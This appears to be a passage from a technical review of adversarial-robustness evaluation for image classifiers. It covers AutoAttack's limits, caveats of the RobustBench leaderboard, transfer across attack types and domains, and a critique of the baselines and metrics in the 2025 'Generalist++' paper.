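AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a network that meets these rules. One network had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and repeating its random-search attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%. Random search doesn't use gradients, so it should not outperform the attacks that do. AutoAttack now warns users when random search lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each network.

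That column can show that an apparent gain is a loss. In April 2026, RobustBench listed MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the already trained WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues. Its robust accuracy was 75.3% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.6 points over the original network. Under an attack adapted to the added operation, it was 73.1%, which is 0.6 points below the original. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 2.1 points likewise became a loss of 0.4.

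The RobustBench leaderboard marks entries that use extra data, because such data raise both standard and robust accuracy, but it does not count generated images as extra data. The top CIFAR-10 network was trained on 300 million generated images and is listed as using no extra data, with a note about the generated images under its title. The mark shows whether an entry used outside images, but two entries without it may still differ too much for their training methods to be compared. TRADES with AWP reached 56.2% robust accuracy using only the original 50,000 images, while the top entry reached 73.7% using generated images, a much larger network and far more computation.

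RobustBench lists each network's design, and notes under the titles mention special aims such as small size or fast training, but it sets no limit on network size or training time. It is therefore a good place to look up how robust a particular network is, but a poor one to find out why. The best evidence about the cause is usually a pair of networks in a single paper that differ in only one respect.

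### Other attacks and other data

A gain at one attack size may not hold at another. Carmon and colleagues tested robust self-training at sizes from about 2/255 to 10/255 and found that its lead over TRADES persisted.

A different type of attack is a harder test. An $\ell_2$ attack of length 0.5 may change one colour value by 128 levels, which the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 8/255 may change all 3,072 values at once, giving an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74. The ranking of methods can depend on the type of attack. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10, a variant of adversarial training designed to preserve standard accuracy was 3.9 points less robust than plain adversarial training under $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack but 5.7 points more robust under the $\ell_2$ version. AWP improved robustness to both types, but Wu and colleagues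 trained a separate network for each, so their results do not show that one network resists both.

Among the networks that Croce and colleagues collected, those with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also did better on blurred or noisy pictures and on similar pictures from other sources. These networks often had higher standard accuracy too, which could explain part of the link. However, robust training made networks worse at recognising pictures that belong to none of the classes. Extra data can help ordinary networks with this, but it did not help robust networks in the same way.

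*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases, so it may be a less reliable test on larger images. The paper also argues that changes of 8/255 are so easy to detect that almost no such attack would succeed in practice. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both it and the classifier, which standard AutoAttack does not do. Still, robust accuracy at 8/255 is a poor estimate of how often attacks would succeed against a system that screens its inputs.

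The evidence on larger images is stronger for generated data than for AWP. In 2026, Huang and colleagues gained about five points on ImageNet by adding generated images, while the original AWP experiments used only 32×32-pixel images.

Gains on images are also a poor guide to gains on text or graphs. Attackers replace words in text and add or remove links in graphs, so a limit of 8/255 on pixel changes has no direct equivalent. Pseudo-labels must remain correct under the attack, and removing the word "not" from a review can reverse its meaning. In a graph, the unlabelled nodes may include the test nodes, so part of a gain could come from training on the test inputs. AWP is easier to carry over because a language model's weights can be shifted just as an image classifier's can. But the useful size of the shift may differ, and the gain would have to be measured again.

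### A paper from 2025

The results in *Generalist++* are useful practice in judging a reported gain, although the paper tests neither unlabelled pictures nor AWP. Wang and colleagues train copies of one network on different tasks, such as classifying unmodified pictures and resisting $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They keep a running average of the copies' weights and, later in training, periodically reset each copy to that average. The table compares the version trained on these two tasks with other results from the same paper and from the AWP paper, all on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack.

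| Training | Source of the figures | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Wang and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | 91.0% | 52.9% |
| Plain adversarial training | Wang and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | 87.3% | 46.1% |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | Wang and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | 87.2% | 49.8% |
| Plain adversarial training | AWP paper | WRN-34-10 | 86.1% | 52.6% |
| TRADES | AWP paper | WRN-34-10 | 84.7% | 53.1% |
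| TRADES with AWP | AWP paper | WRN-34-10 | 85.4% | 56.2% |

AutoAttack is a good attack, and Generalist's gain over plain adversarial training holds up reasonably well under it, at 6.8 points compared with 7.9 under 20-step PGD. The baselines are a weaker part of the evaluation. Plain adversarial training reached 52.6% in the AWP paper with a similar network, which would leave a gain of only 0.3 points. The TRADES baseline uses $\beta=1$, which favours standard accuracy, and the usual TRADES network is slightly more robust than Generalist. With a ResNet-18, Generalist reached 50.0% under 20-step PGD, compared with 52.8% for an early-stopped network of similar size in the AWP paper. However, Generalist's standard accuracy is five to six points higher than that of the larger networks with similar robust accuracy.

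The finished network is no larger than the baselines. In this version, the copy that learns from unmodified pictures adds only one pass to the eleven that each adversarial update already takes. A version that trains against both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks takes about twice the computation of plain adversarial training. Both versions also average weights over time, which alone added 1.3 to 2.6 points to plain adversarial training in earlier experiments. A baseline with the same averaging would show how much the separate tasks contribute.

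Wang and colleagues define "union" robustness as the average of the robust accuracies under the two types of attack, although the name suggests the share of pictures that withstand both. Their ResNet-18 trained against both attacks scored 46.2% under $\ell_\infty$ and 65.1% under $\ell_2$, an average of 55.7%, but at most 46.2% of the pictures can have withstood both. A competing method had a lower average, 52.0%, but scored 48.3% under $\ell_\infty$ and might have a larger share of pictures that withstand both. One average for CIFAR-100 also appears to be a misprint, because the table gives 33.8% but the two accuracies beside it, 24.2% and 38.3%, average 31.2%.

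The ImageNet gains over plain adversarial training are small: 0.9 points of $\ell_\infty$ robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 and 1.5 for a wider network, measured on 5,000 images. Wang and colleagues omit the standard deviations because they are below 0.5 points, so the 0.9-point gain could be partly due to chance.

The improvement in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is probably real, because it is large and persists against stronger baselines. The improvement in robust accuracy may come mostly from weak baselines. Retraining plain adversarial training and TRADES on the same network, with early stopping and weight averaging, would show whether it does.
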